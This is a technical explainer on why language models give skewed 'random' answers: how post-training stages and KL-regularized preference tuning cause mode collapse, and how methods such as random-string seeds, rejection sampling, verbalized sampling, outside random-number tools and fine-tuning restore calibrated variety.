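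Training pushes a base model to match the spread of answers in a population. It penalizes the model by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If 28.4% of a crowd say 7 and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine digits, a model that matches the crowd has an average penalty of 3.13 bits, and a uniform model has 3.32. A model that gives 7 a probability of 97% and splits the rest evenly has a penalty of 5.9 bits, far worse than the uniform model. Predicting the crowd's answers therefore cannot teach a model to say 7 nearly every time.

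In the available measurements, base models' number choices are about as uneven as those of a crowd of people, and post-trained models' choices are much more uneven. In the human studies, where people chose from 0 to 9, the excess of 7s alone puts the answers at least 0.18 from uniform. For choices from 1 to 10, the median distance is 0.19 for the base models Ansari tested and 0.74 for the post-trained models. The human and model ranges differ slightly, and two distributions can be equally far from uniform but favor different numbers.

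Base models therefore come closer to reproducing the mix of answers a population gives, while a post-trained model behaves more like one person with a fixed habit. That habit isn't necessarily common among people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always answers 47, for example, and there is no evidence that people choose that number especially often.

A base model also approximates the people who write the text rather than the general public, and writers do not mention everything equally often. Wagner and Abend cite a study in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, probably because writers see no need to say that a banana is yellow. Random numbers may be distorted in a similar way. From 1 to 100, 50 was the favourite of four of the 16 base models, and 42 came second as the favourite of three. In Nelson's experiment, 42 was popular as a favourite number but not as a random one.

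## How training after pretraining narrows the choice

After pretraining on text prediction, a base model's number choices are about as uneven as a crowd's. A chat model that answers 7 or 47 almost every time must therefore get much of its bias from post-training. The first stage of post-training is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The next is preference tuning, which uses either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse replies. Some developers then add reinforcement learning that rewards answers software can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

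West and Potts measured the combined effect on Llama 3.1. They asked each version for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models already chose 7 most often, and post-training made this preference much stronger. On a chi-squared measure, the four post-trained versions of each size were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as their base model.

Of the four versions, Meta's own chat model was the furthest from uniform and gave 7 most of the time. The other three came from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe, and the one that had only SFT was the least biased. The 70-billion-parameter model was further from uniform than the 8-billion-parameter one in every comparison, including the one between base models.

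### Looking for the responsible stage

The first widely discussed account of this narrowing was a post that the AI safety company Conjecture published in November 2022. It described text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that kept giving the same few answers where many would have been valid, which researchers call mode collapse. The original title attributed the collapse to RLHF, but several sources then told the author that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. The author shortened the title to *Mysteries of mode collapse* and told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post mentioned RLHF.

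Another forum post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, argued that RLHF was not especially to blame. A critic replied that reinforcement learning has a long history of collapsing onto a few outputs, and that ChatGPT kept writing rhymed poems when told not to, although older models easily wrote unrhymed ones.

OLMo 2 allows a more careful test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Jang and colleagues tested every copy on the five targets from their comparison of prompts, again with 200 separate calls for each.

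| OLMo 2 version | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

Every stage increased the error. SFT and DPO added about 0.09 each, and the final stage added 0.03.

Public descriptions of the chat version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model mention SFT but no RLHF. The model's average distance still rose from 0.20 to 0.45, so preference tuning cannot be the only cause.

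Creative writing shows a similar pattern. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models continue poems and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT version 20.8% and the DPO version 10.8%, so each stage removed about half of the remaining variety.

Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved the variety of answers and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which the stage that reduced variety most differed between model families. It also cites a study in which RLHF made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on the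 variety of replies to general instructions. Which stage reduces variety most probably depends on the model, its training data and the task.

The OLMo 2 results don't settle the question either, because each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced. DPO might do much less to a base model than to one whose choices SFT has already narrowed. The last stage may have had little further effect because the earlier ones had left less variety. Researchers would have to train versions with different combinations of stages to separate these effects.

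### Scaling the change in the weights

Base models and chat models also need different prompts. Jang and colleagues showed the base models three solved examples before each question and gave the chat models a plain request, so part of the gap between them could come from the prompts.

To rule this out, they kept the prompt with examples for every model and varied only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They took the difference between the tuned and the base weights and added a fraction s of it to the base model:

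weights(s) = base + s × (tuned − base)

Setting s = 0 gives the base model, and s = 1 gives the released tuned model. At s = 1.25, the weights go a quarter further in the same direction. The table also shows the probability of the model's most likely answer, averaged over the five targets.

| Fraction of the change (s) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT: distance | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
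| OLMo 2: top answer's probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5, base to chat: distance | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5: top answer's probability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

For OLMo 2, the SFT version's distance was almost the same with either prompt (0.317 and 0.321). For Qwen2.5, the chat version's distance was 0.540 with its usual chat prompt and 0.459 with the solved examples, so about three quarters of its gap from the base model remains when both get the same prompt.

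More training alone did not narrow the answers, at least in this model family. Qwen2.5-Coder's developers started from the same base model and continued pretraining it on trillions of tokens, without tuning it to follow instructions. The resulting model's distance was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203.

On average, the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 followed the stated odds about as poorly as a model that ignored them and chose evenly among the options. Such a model would have an average distance of 0.18 from these five targets, which the noise in 200 draws would raise to about 0.20. The base models averaged 0.19 to 0.20. They did better than an even choice on the 70/30 target, where their distances were 0.15, 0.03 and 0.08 instead of 0.20, but little or no better on the two uneven choices among five numbers. The averages therefore do not support the idea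 that base models are good at following stated odds and that post-training destroys the skill.

At the other extreme, a model that always gave an option with the highest probability would average 0.54, the same score as Qwen2.5's chat version. Post-training seems mostly to have replaced varied answers, which only loosely followed the odds, with single answers.

However, the base version of Llama 3.1 could follow the odds when it wrote lists of 20 draws. Its lists differed from the five targets by 0.01 to 0.17, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for the chat version. Post-training therefore made single answers worse but lists slightly better.

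Jang and colleagues compared only pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. West and Potts found the same direction of change at 70 billion, but only for Llama 3.1. Outside researchers cannot run this comparison on GPT-4o or Claude, because their developers have not released the base models.

### What preference tuning aims for

For preference tuning, one can work out exactly which distribution the training aims for. In RLHF, raters compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply y a score r(y) that predicts the raters' choices:

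P(raters prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Raters would choose each reply half the time if the two scores were equal, and the higher-scoring reply 52.5% of the time if the scores differed by 0.1.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise its average reward. If nothing else mattered, the best strategy would be to always give the reply with the highest score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this objective flawed for that reason. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it was before this stage. With π(y) for the trained model's probability of reply y and π_ref(y) for the reference model's, training maximizes

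J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from earlier, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best π, define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

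r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Putting this into J cancels the reference model and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible model is π*. DPO trains the model toward the same kind of optimum without a separate reward model.

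GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to compare any two replies:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β]

If a and b have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio does not change. If the reference model splits its answers 60/40, a perfectly trained model would split them 60/40 too, whatever the value of β. So if every number from 1 to 10 earned the same reward, preference tuning would remove invalid replies but would not increase 7's share of the valid ones.

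Even tiny differences in reward can have huge effects, though. Suppose the reference model gives two numbers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, so that raters are almost indifferent. The higher-reward number becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 0.1, and 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.01. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

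Small differences in reward scores could explain why different models settle on different favourite numbers. A reward model is a neural network, so it is unlikely to give 42 and 47 exactly the same score, even if raters have no preference between them. Training could then lead the chat model to repeat the number with the higher score. Researchers could test this by scoring every number from 1 to 100 with an open reward model and comparing the scores with the favourites of a chat model trained with it.

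Unequal rewards can also change which answer is most likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reference model gave an option with a reward of 0.75 about 6.7 times the probability of an option with a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the higher-reward option becomes more likely than the other when β falls below 0.132. In the simulation, the order switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

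### No credit for variety

A reward model scores one reply at a time, so the score for a random number doesn't depend on how often the language model gave that number in other conversations. If all acceptable numbers score the same, a language model that always answers 7 earns the same average reward as one that picks evenly. If 7 scores even slightly higher than the other numbers, always answering 7 earns the most.

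Developers would have to score several answers together to reward variety as text prediction does. Jang and colleagues propose this among other changes to training.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common training settings lead to collapse even with perfect optimization. They describe two ways this happens. When rewards differ and the penalty is weak, the optimum concentrates on the answers with the highest reward. When rewards are equal but the reference model strongly favours one answer, the optimum keeps that preference. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence in the penalty does not change the equal-reward case, because the ratios between the answers' probabilities stay the same.

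In the second case, training fails to restore variety, which cannot explain how a model with a weak preference acquires a strong one. The title's claim that the method is "designed" to collapse therefore holds for random numbers only if the rewards differ or the reference model is already lopsided.

Their most relevant experiment produced a result that the formula does not predict. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to give a random integer, either 1 or 2, when asked. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With standard training, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the original model favoured. At the optimum, the ratio of 1s to 2s would have been the same as in the original model, so the optimum cannot explain a run that settled on 2.

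The training process itself is a likely cause. Reinforcement learning draws replies from the current model and makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose a batch contains six 1s, three 2s and one badly formatted reply. Training then reinforces 1 twice as often as 2, so the next batch will probably contain more 1s. In a small batch, 2 might appear more often by chance, and training would then favor 2 instead.

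The penalty is supposed to counteract this drift, but it is very weak at typical settings. If the original model splits its answers 60/40 and the trained model always gives the more common one, the KL divergence is log(1/0.6) = 0.51, so the penalty is 0.51β. GX-Chen and colleagues used values of β that included 0.001 and 0.03, which give penalties of 0.0005 and 0.015, compared with a reward of 1 for a valid answer.

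*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that the objective causes this kind of collapse, which researchers commonly attribute to too little exploration or too weak a penalty. According to the paper, maximizing the average reward itself pushes a model towards a few of many equally good outcomes, and the KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure". On this view, a stronger penalty can slow or stop the collapse, but developers have to tune it carefully, and it also limits changes they want.

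### Raters' preference for familiar text

Differences in reward need not be accidental. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters systematically prefer typical text, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people like things more after seeing them often, and that they judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and of higher quality. A base model's probability for a reply is a convenient measure of how typical the reply is, so Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

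r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the reply's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for π* turns the second term into another factor of π_ref:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

When several replies are equally useful, only the first factor distinguishes them. In that case, training raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them, which makes the most likely reply even more likely.

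A reference model might choose between two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If α is twice β, the power is 3, so the odds become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and the split is about 77% to 23%. If α is nine times β, the power is 10, so the odds become about 58 to 1 and the split is about 98% to 2%.

The same arithmetic shows how a human preference could become a model's nearly fixed answer. Suppose a reference model outputs 7 as often as people did in the psychological studies, 28.4% of the time, and divides the rest evenly among nine other numbers. A power of about 4.5 would raise the share of 7 to 97%, the same as in GPT-4o's answers.

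To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of replies with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each made of two replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the reply with the higher probability under the base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

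These estimates make it very likely that raters favour probable text, but equally correct replies can still differ in quality. A more probable reply may also be clearer or better organized, and raters would be right to prefer it. Dividing the estimates by a typical β is also not enough to find the power, because the estimates depend on HelpSteer's rating scale and on probabilities averaged over the tokens of a reply, while developers train reward models on other data and scales.

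West and Potts provide some independent evidence from poetry. People on a survey platform compared short poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two post-trained versions, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks. On all four topics, the poem judged most original came from the base model. But preference correlated at only −0.08 with originality, compared with 0.34 with pleasantness, so training on such preferences would do little to reward unusual poems. The study used only 15 poems per topic, and pleasant poems are not necessarily typical ones.

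Nobody has shown that raters prefer some random numbers to others. Most replies in HelpSteer are much longer than a number, and a rater who sees "7" and "3" as answers to the same request has little reason to prefer one. But if β is small, even a slight preference would be enough to narrow the model's choices. Typicality bias also cannot explain the narrowing in Mistral's chat model if its developers really used no preference data.

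### What sharpening leaves unexplained

Typicality bias alone does not explain the figures that Gu and colleagues reported for OLMo3-7B, because it would sharpen the base model's preferences without changing their order. The base model's most likely digits were 4, 3, 5 and 7, in that order, all with probabilities between 11% and 14%. Raising all ten probabilities to the tenth power and rescaling them to sum to 100% would give 4 about 40%, 3 about 30%, 5 about 16% and 7 about 9%. In the post-trained model, 3 had 69.4% and 7 had 15.5%, while 4 had fallen to 4.4%.

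The base probabilities are close together, so a small change in the prompt could reorder them. But Ansari found that above 10, a base model's most likely number did not predict the post-trained model's.

Sharpening should also be reversible. Raising probabilities to the power 3 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/3, so a temperature of 3 would restore the original distribution exactly. West and Potts tried something similar with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They raised each post-trained model's temperature, up to 3, until the entropy of its next token was at least as high as the base model's. The post-trained models' numbers remained further from uniform than the base model's, and much of the added randomness went to tokens that were not valid answers.

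This is evidence against pure sharpening, although the comparison is not exact. The post-trained models used their own chat formats, and West and Potts sometimes worded the request differently for the base models.

Typicality bias could fit these results if SFT changes the order of the answers first. The reference model in preference tuning is usually the SFT model, not the base model, so preference tuning would make the SFT model's favourite answers even more likely. Accidental differences in reward could then reorder the answers again.

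SFT uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, not a reward to maximize, and Skobelev and colleagues used it to bring models' answers closer to the variety in human survey responses. Its effect on random numbers should therefore depend on its examples. If only a few answer a request for a random number, the model could overfit to those answers. If none do, it has to generalize from other requests, most of which call for one good answer.

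Language models also have favourites when they write stories, and remarkably often write about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

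## What restores randomness, and what does not

Most language model users cannot retrain the model, so they would naturally try raising the temperature. Temperature divides the logits, so some setting should turn a lopsided choice between two answers into the odds a user wants.

### Temperature and cutoffs

If A's logit exceeds B's by g, the odds of A against B at temperature T are exp(g/T) to 1. Setting exp(g/T) equal to 0.7/0.3 and solving for T gives the temperature for a 70/30 split:

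T = g / ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ g / 0.847

Jang and colleagues consider a gap g of 14, slightly smaller than the one they measured in GPT-4o's 70/30 task. Getting a 70/30 split from that gap would require a temperature T of about 16.5, but the interface allows at most 2. Even at 2, B would come up only once in about 1,100 answers. The gap ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 across their targets, so no single temperature would work for all of them. No temperature would produce an exact 50/50 split, because exp(g/T) only approaches 1 as T grows without limit.

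Removing the cap would not help, because a high temperature also raises the probability of every token that isn't an answer. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each have a logit 30 points below A's. At T = 1, their combined probability is about one in 100 million. At T = 16.5, it is more than 99.9%, so the model would almost always output nonsense.

Foster tried temperatures from 0.25 to 2 on three open models, dropping any setting that made more than 5% of trial replies unusable. At the remaining settings, when Gemma 4 answered without reasoning first, it chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 requests that stated uneven odds. Qwen3.8's answers became less extreme as the temperature rose, but none of the three models followed the stated probabilities.

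*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why flattening the probabilities tends to add errors before it adds much variety. In the 14 models studied, acceptable tokens did not reliably rank above unacceptable ones. Most of the probability was on a few answers, and the rest was spread over a long tail of acceptable and unacceptable tokens.

Researchers checked a model's ranking of next tokens by adding many different tokens to the start of a text, letting the model finish each version, and having another model judge whether the result made sense. In a story-writing task with a Qwen3.5 model, they followed the ranking down to the 80,000th token and still found acceptable continuations far down the list, among many bad ones. Methods such as top-p keep only the tokens above some cutoff, so a tight cutoff excludes good continuations, while a loose one lets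 in nonsense.

When the researchers restricted the first two tokens of a text to those the judge had accepted, the variety of meanings scored 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 for sampling without a cutoff. Scores varied a lot between prompts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Even if a model ranked all ten digits above every other token, their probabilities could still be uneven. Suppose each token is r times as likely as the one ranked just above it. The probability of drawing a non-digit is then r¹⁰. Keeping it at 1% requires r = 0.63, which gives the top digit a probability of 37% and the tenth 0.6%. A higher temperature moves r towards 1 and evens out the digits, but it also makes non-digits more likely. At r = 0.9, the model would fail to give a digit 35% of the time, and the top digit would still be 2.6 times as likely as the tenth.

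The loss compounds over longer answers. At r = 0.63, one digit has the same entropy as an even choice among 5.6 digits. Three digits in a row have the same entropy as an even choice among 178 sequences, out of a possible 1,000. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result and saw the same trend when they computed the exact probability of every two-, three- and four-digit sequence in the chat version of OLMo 3.

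Their test with US states was more encouraging. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random state, the acceptable tokens ranked at the top, so a cutoff that kept exactly the right number of tokens at every step could reach perfect validity and variety. Standard cutoffs fell short because the right number changes from step to step. But the researchers had to supply that number themselves, and anyone with the full list of options can have ordinary software pick one at random.

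### Random strings written by the model

Another approach spreads the choice over many tokens. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string and then calculate its answer from that string.

Suppose the model writes "k7Q", although real strings would be longer. The standard codes for these characters are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. For a 70/30 choice, remainders from 0 to 6 could mean A and 7 to 9 could mean B, so the answer is A. The prompt lets the model choose the method. DeepSeek-R1 usually added the codes like this when the odds were even. For uneven odds it often used a rolling hash, which multiplies each code by a different power of a fixed number before adding, so that the order of the characters also matters.

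This resembles the written procedure that Jang and colleagues tested. That procedure failed because the numbers GPT-4o made up were not random enough. Using a remainder is less vulnerable to this problem, because changing one character of the string usually changes the remainder.

Misaki and Akiba show how a long string can wash out the bias of its characters. For an even choice among M options, where M is a prime number, the distance from uniform is at most

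½ √(M − 1) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the uniform distribution and the distribution of character i's remainder after division by M. With seven options and 16 characters, each at a distance of 0.25, the bound is about 0.00002. The proof assumes that the characters are independent. Another theorem in the paper allows some dependence, but it needs a randomly chosen hash function and requires every possible character to have at least some minimum probability at every position.

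They asked five models for 100 answers at a time and repeated each test ten times. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution, in thousandths and computed with natural logarithms, for a 30/70 coin and for a choice among nine options, one with a probability of 36% and the others 8% each.

| Model | Coin, plain request | Coin, with string | Nine options, plain request | Nine options, with string |
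|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| Random number generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

GPT-4o scored 117.3 on the coin, exactly what a model would score by always answering with the likelier side. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came close to a real random number generator, and the other three models improved greatly but did not get as close. Of the 25 combinations of model and target, only QwQ-32B on a fair coin did worse with the string, by an amount well within the noise.

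Misaki and Akiba also compared the method with simpler ones on DeepSeek-R1, using up to 64 options. The best of these used 50 rewordings of the request and shuffled the options, a technique that some simulated surveys also use. It worked well when all options had equal odds but less well when the odds were uneven, because shuffling removes a preference for certain positions but doesn't produce the right proportions.

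The calculation adds no randomness, so if the model wrote the same string in every call, it would give the same answer every time. The variety comes from the sampling software, which draws each token of the string. In many of those draws, the probabilities are much more even than in the draw for a one-word answer. Misaki and Akiba found that strings written one after another at temperature zero became more complex when the model reasoned for longer. But a new conversation at temperature zero would produce the same complex strings again, apart from rounding differences.

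A test from August 2026 casts doubt on whether the strings are random. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models for 16-character strings drawn from the 95 printable characters, and collected 16,000 characters from each model. No model used the characters evenly. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95, and the models as a group favoured digits and symbols such as # and @. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

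Uneven character frequencies do less damage than the repeated opening, because a 16-character string can hold far more entropy than the task needs. Sixteen independent and equally likely characters from a set of 29 would carry 78 bits, while a choice among 100 numbers needs only 6.64. With the repeated opening, half of the string may hardly vary. If the model then uses only the first character, its answers will be badly skewed. Misaki and Akiba report a failure of this kind in QwQ-32B.

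In Guo and colleagues' remedy, called dual-seed comparison, the model writes two strings, shuffles the characters of each, and compares them position by position. It writes 1 where the first string's character has the higher character code and 0 otherwise. If the shuffled strings are "K7mP" and "a3Zx", the pairs of codes are 75 and 97, 55 and 51, 109 and 90, and 80 and 120, which gives 0110. This is 6 in binary, and dividing it by the 16 possible values gives 0.375. The model then converts this number into a draw from the target distribution, as sampling software does.

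The comparison cancels a preference for certain characters if both strings share it. When the two characters at a position are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the higher one, and ties count as 0:

P(bit = 1) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2

For 29 equally likely characters, the probability of a tie is 1/29, so each bit is 1 about 48% of the time. The argument fails if the second string depends on the first, or if the model writes the same pair in every call.

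Guo and colleagues tested the method on five models and five continuous distributions, including the uniform and the normal, with 1,000 calls for each combination. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the answers and the target. Dual-seed comparison had the smallest average gap in 24 of the 25 combinations. Across this measure and one other, it reduced error by a median of 58.5% compared with the better of the two alternatives, a plain request and a single string.

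The results were still often distinguishable from correct draws. With batches of 200, a gap above 0.096 is significant at the 5% level, and the average gap was below this threshold in only 12 of the 25 combinations. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0.72 with a plain request for a uniform number to 0.24 with one string and 0.14 with two, but even its best result was still above this threshold. Most of the remaining error was already present after the comparison step. Strings from a computer program reduced the error further, which suggests that the models' strings were a bigger problem than their arithmetic.

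A single string sometimes did worse than a plain request in this study. That result is weak evidence about how well it works for choices between a few options, because Misaki and Akiba designed it for such choices and left the calculation to the model. Dual-seed comparison also helped with a task of that kind. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote four-option medical questions, a shortened version reduced the share whose correct answer was C from 64% to 25%.

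### Sharing the work with other software

Outside software can also make part of the draw. In rejection sampling, a standard statistical method, a program proposes draws from an easy distribution Q and then discards some of them so that the rest follow the target P. It accepts a proposed value x with probability

P(x) / (M × Q(x))

where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). Suppose the target is 70% ones and 30% zeros and the proposals come from a fair coin. M is then 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so the program accepts every 1 and 43% of the zeros. Out of 100 proposals, about 50 ones and 21 zeros survive, which is the required 70/30 split.

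Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, used language models for the accept-or-reject step. Their prompt describes both distributions in words and shows the model a coin flip made by ordinary software. The model reasons about the flip and answers T to accept or F to reject. If it rejects the flip, the software proposes another in a new request.

The researchers tested 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1 with 100 answers each, and added up the gaps between the target and observed frequencies. A model that always gave the likelier outcome would score 25, while perfect draws would score about 3 because of sampling noise. Averaged over four wordings of the target, Llama 3.1 70B scored 19.8 when asked directly and 6.1 with rejection sampling. Rejection sampling also more than halved the error in most tests on the three other models. Changing only the wording of a direct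 request was less reliable. Stating both probabilities instead of one cut Llama's error from 25.4 to 12.5, but the best wording and the effect of longer reasoning both differed between models.

It seems odd that this works, because the model must still randomly accept or reject every proposed zero in the 70/30 example. To see how much the prompt contributes, Xiao and colleagues always proposed a 1 and treated Llama's acceptances and rejections as the draws. This removed the outside randomness, and the error was 11.9. The unusual prompt therefore helps on its own, but not by improving the model's mathematics. The model often left M out of its calculation, and telling it to include M raised the full method's error from 6.1 to 7.4.

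Xiao and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the algorithm, which reduces the effect of the model's errors. In the 70/30 example, the model only has to randomize when the coin shows 0. If its acceptance rate for zeros is off by five percentage points, the final split is off by at most 3.6 points, according to their formula. But the outside coin also contributes a lot. A model that did not randomize at all, and accepted a flip whenever the correct acceptance probability was above one half, would score about 14 instead of 25.

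In verbalized sampling, software makes the final choice instead of the model. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five responses to a request, each with a numerical probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, describes the next step, in which software draws one response using those probabilities. Jang and colleagues' prompt, which asks the model to state the probabilities, is essentially the same method and worked well with GPT-4o.

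Zhang and colleagues designed verbalized sampling to get around typicality bias. They argue that a request for one joke leads to the most typical joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities leads to a typical distribution of jokes, which is closer to what the base model learned. In their creative-writing tests, the method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Users can ask for still more variety by requiring every listed response to have a probability below, say, 10%.

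When Claude Sonnet 4 listed US states in this way, the average probabilities it gave them closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12). This is useful for recovering what a model learned in pretraining, but a user who wants each state to have a 2% chance would have to say so.

Much of the extra variety from verbalized sampling may come from writing several responses together. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions, and finds that verbalized sampling does about as well or slightly worse. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the correct ones with the plain request and 87% when it also had to state probabilities. With a different prompt format, the figures were 76% and 78%. The probabilities seem to add little when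 the goal is to collect many different answers, but they are needed when one answer should come up more often than another.

### Giving the model a random number

When the odds are known, the simplest remedy is to give the model a random number from an outside source. Foster gave six models a tool that returns a new random number between 0 and 1. The models could request up to four numbers per decision and chose whether and how to use them. The task was the same two-letter choice as before, with nine stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. All six reasoned before answering, with and without the tool.

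| Model | Average error without the tool (percentage points) | With the tool | Expected from exact draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The last column is higher for the first three models because Foster collected only 120 answers per probability from them, compared with 480 from the open models. All six models were about as accurate as a correct procedure would be with the same number of answers.

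Without the tool, the models chose with almost no randomness. A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split its choices evenly when the odds were even, would have an average error of 15.4 points, and Gemini's was 15.5. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's error from 9.1 points to 18.4. With the tool, the models chose the less likely letter about as often as they should have when the odds were uneven. For example, Gemma 4 chose it 663 times in 3,840 decisions, compared with an expected 666.

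The models also used the tool nearly every time they needed it, four of them in every decision and the other two in more than 99%. However, they had clear instructions to follow a stated probability. When some of the same models had to work out their own strategy in a game, they often didn't use the tool.

The operator can also supply randomness without a tool by putting a random number in the prompt. Gu and colleagues did this successfully with Qwen3 models. Misaki and Akiba had similar success when they gave DeepSeek-R1 a new random string in each prompt, although when the options had unequal probabilities, the model did slightly better with strings it wrote itself. They suggest that it can calculate more easily with strings it chooses.

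### Retraining

Training can correct the probabilities themselves. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, which they call the collision probability:

C = Σ p²

The collision ratio is the model's C divided by the target's. For a 70/30 split, the target's C is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that always gives the same answer has a C of 1, so its collision ratio is 1/0.58 = 1.72. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and below 1 means too much.

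Researchers trained four chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question, and the researchers compared the model's probabilities with that group's answers. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

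Fine-tuning a model on only a few hundred survey answers could leave it with less variety than before. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human level, but its ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 early in training before it recovered.

Models can also start out too varied. The same four models wrote programs for a set of coding problems, and the researchers compared the structure of these programs with that of correct human solutions. Programs from both Qwen models varied more than the human ones, while programs from both Gemma models varied less. Training on the human solutions moved all four models towards the human level of variety. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's output, but the result depends on having enough examples from the right population.

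A collision ratio of 1 does not guarantee the right distribution, because different distributions can have the same collision probability, just as they can have the same entropy. However, Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's and target's collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, so a model close to the target must have nearly the right variety.

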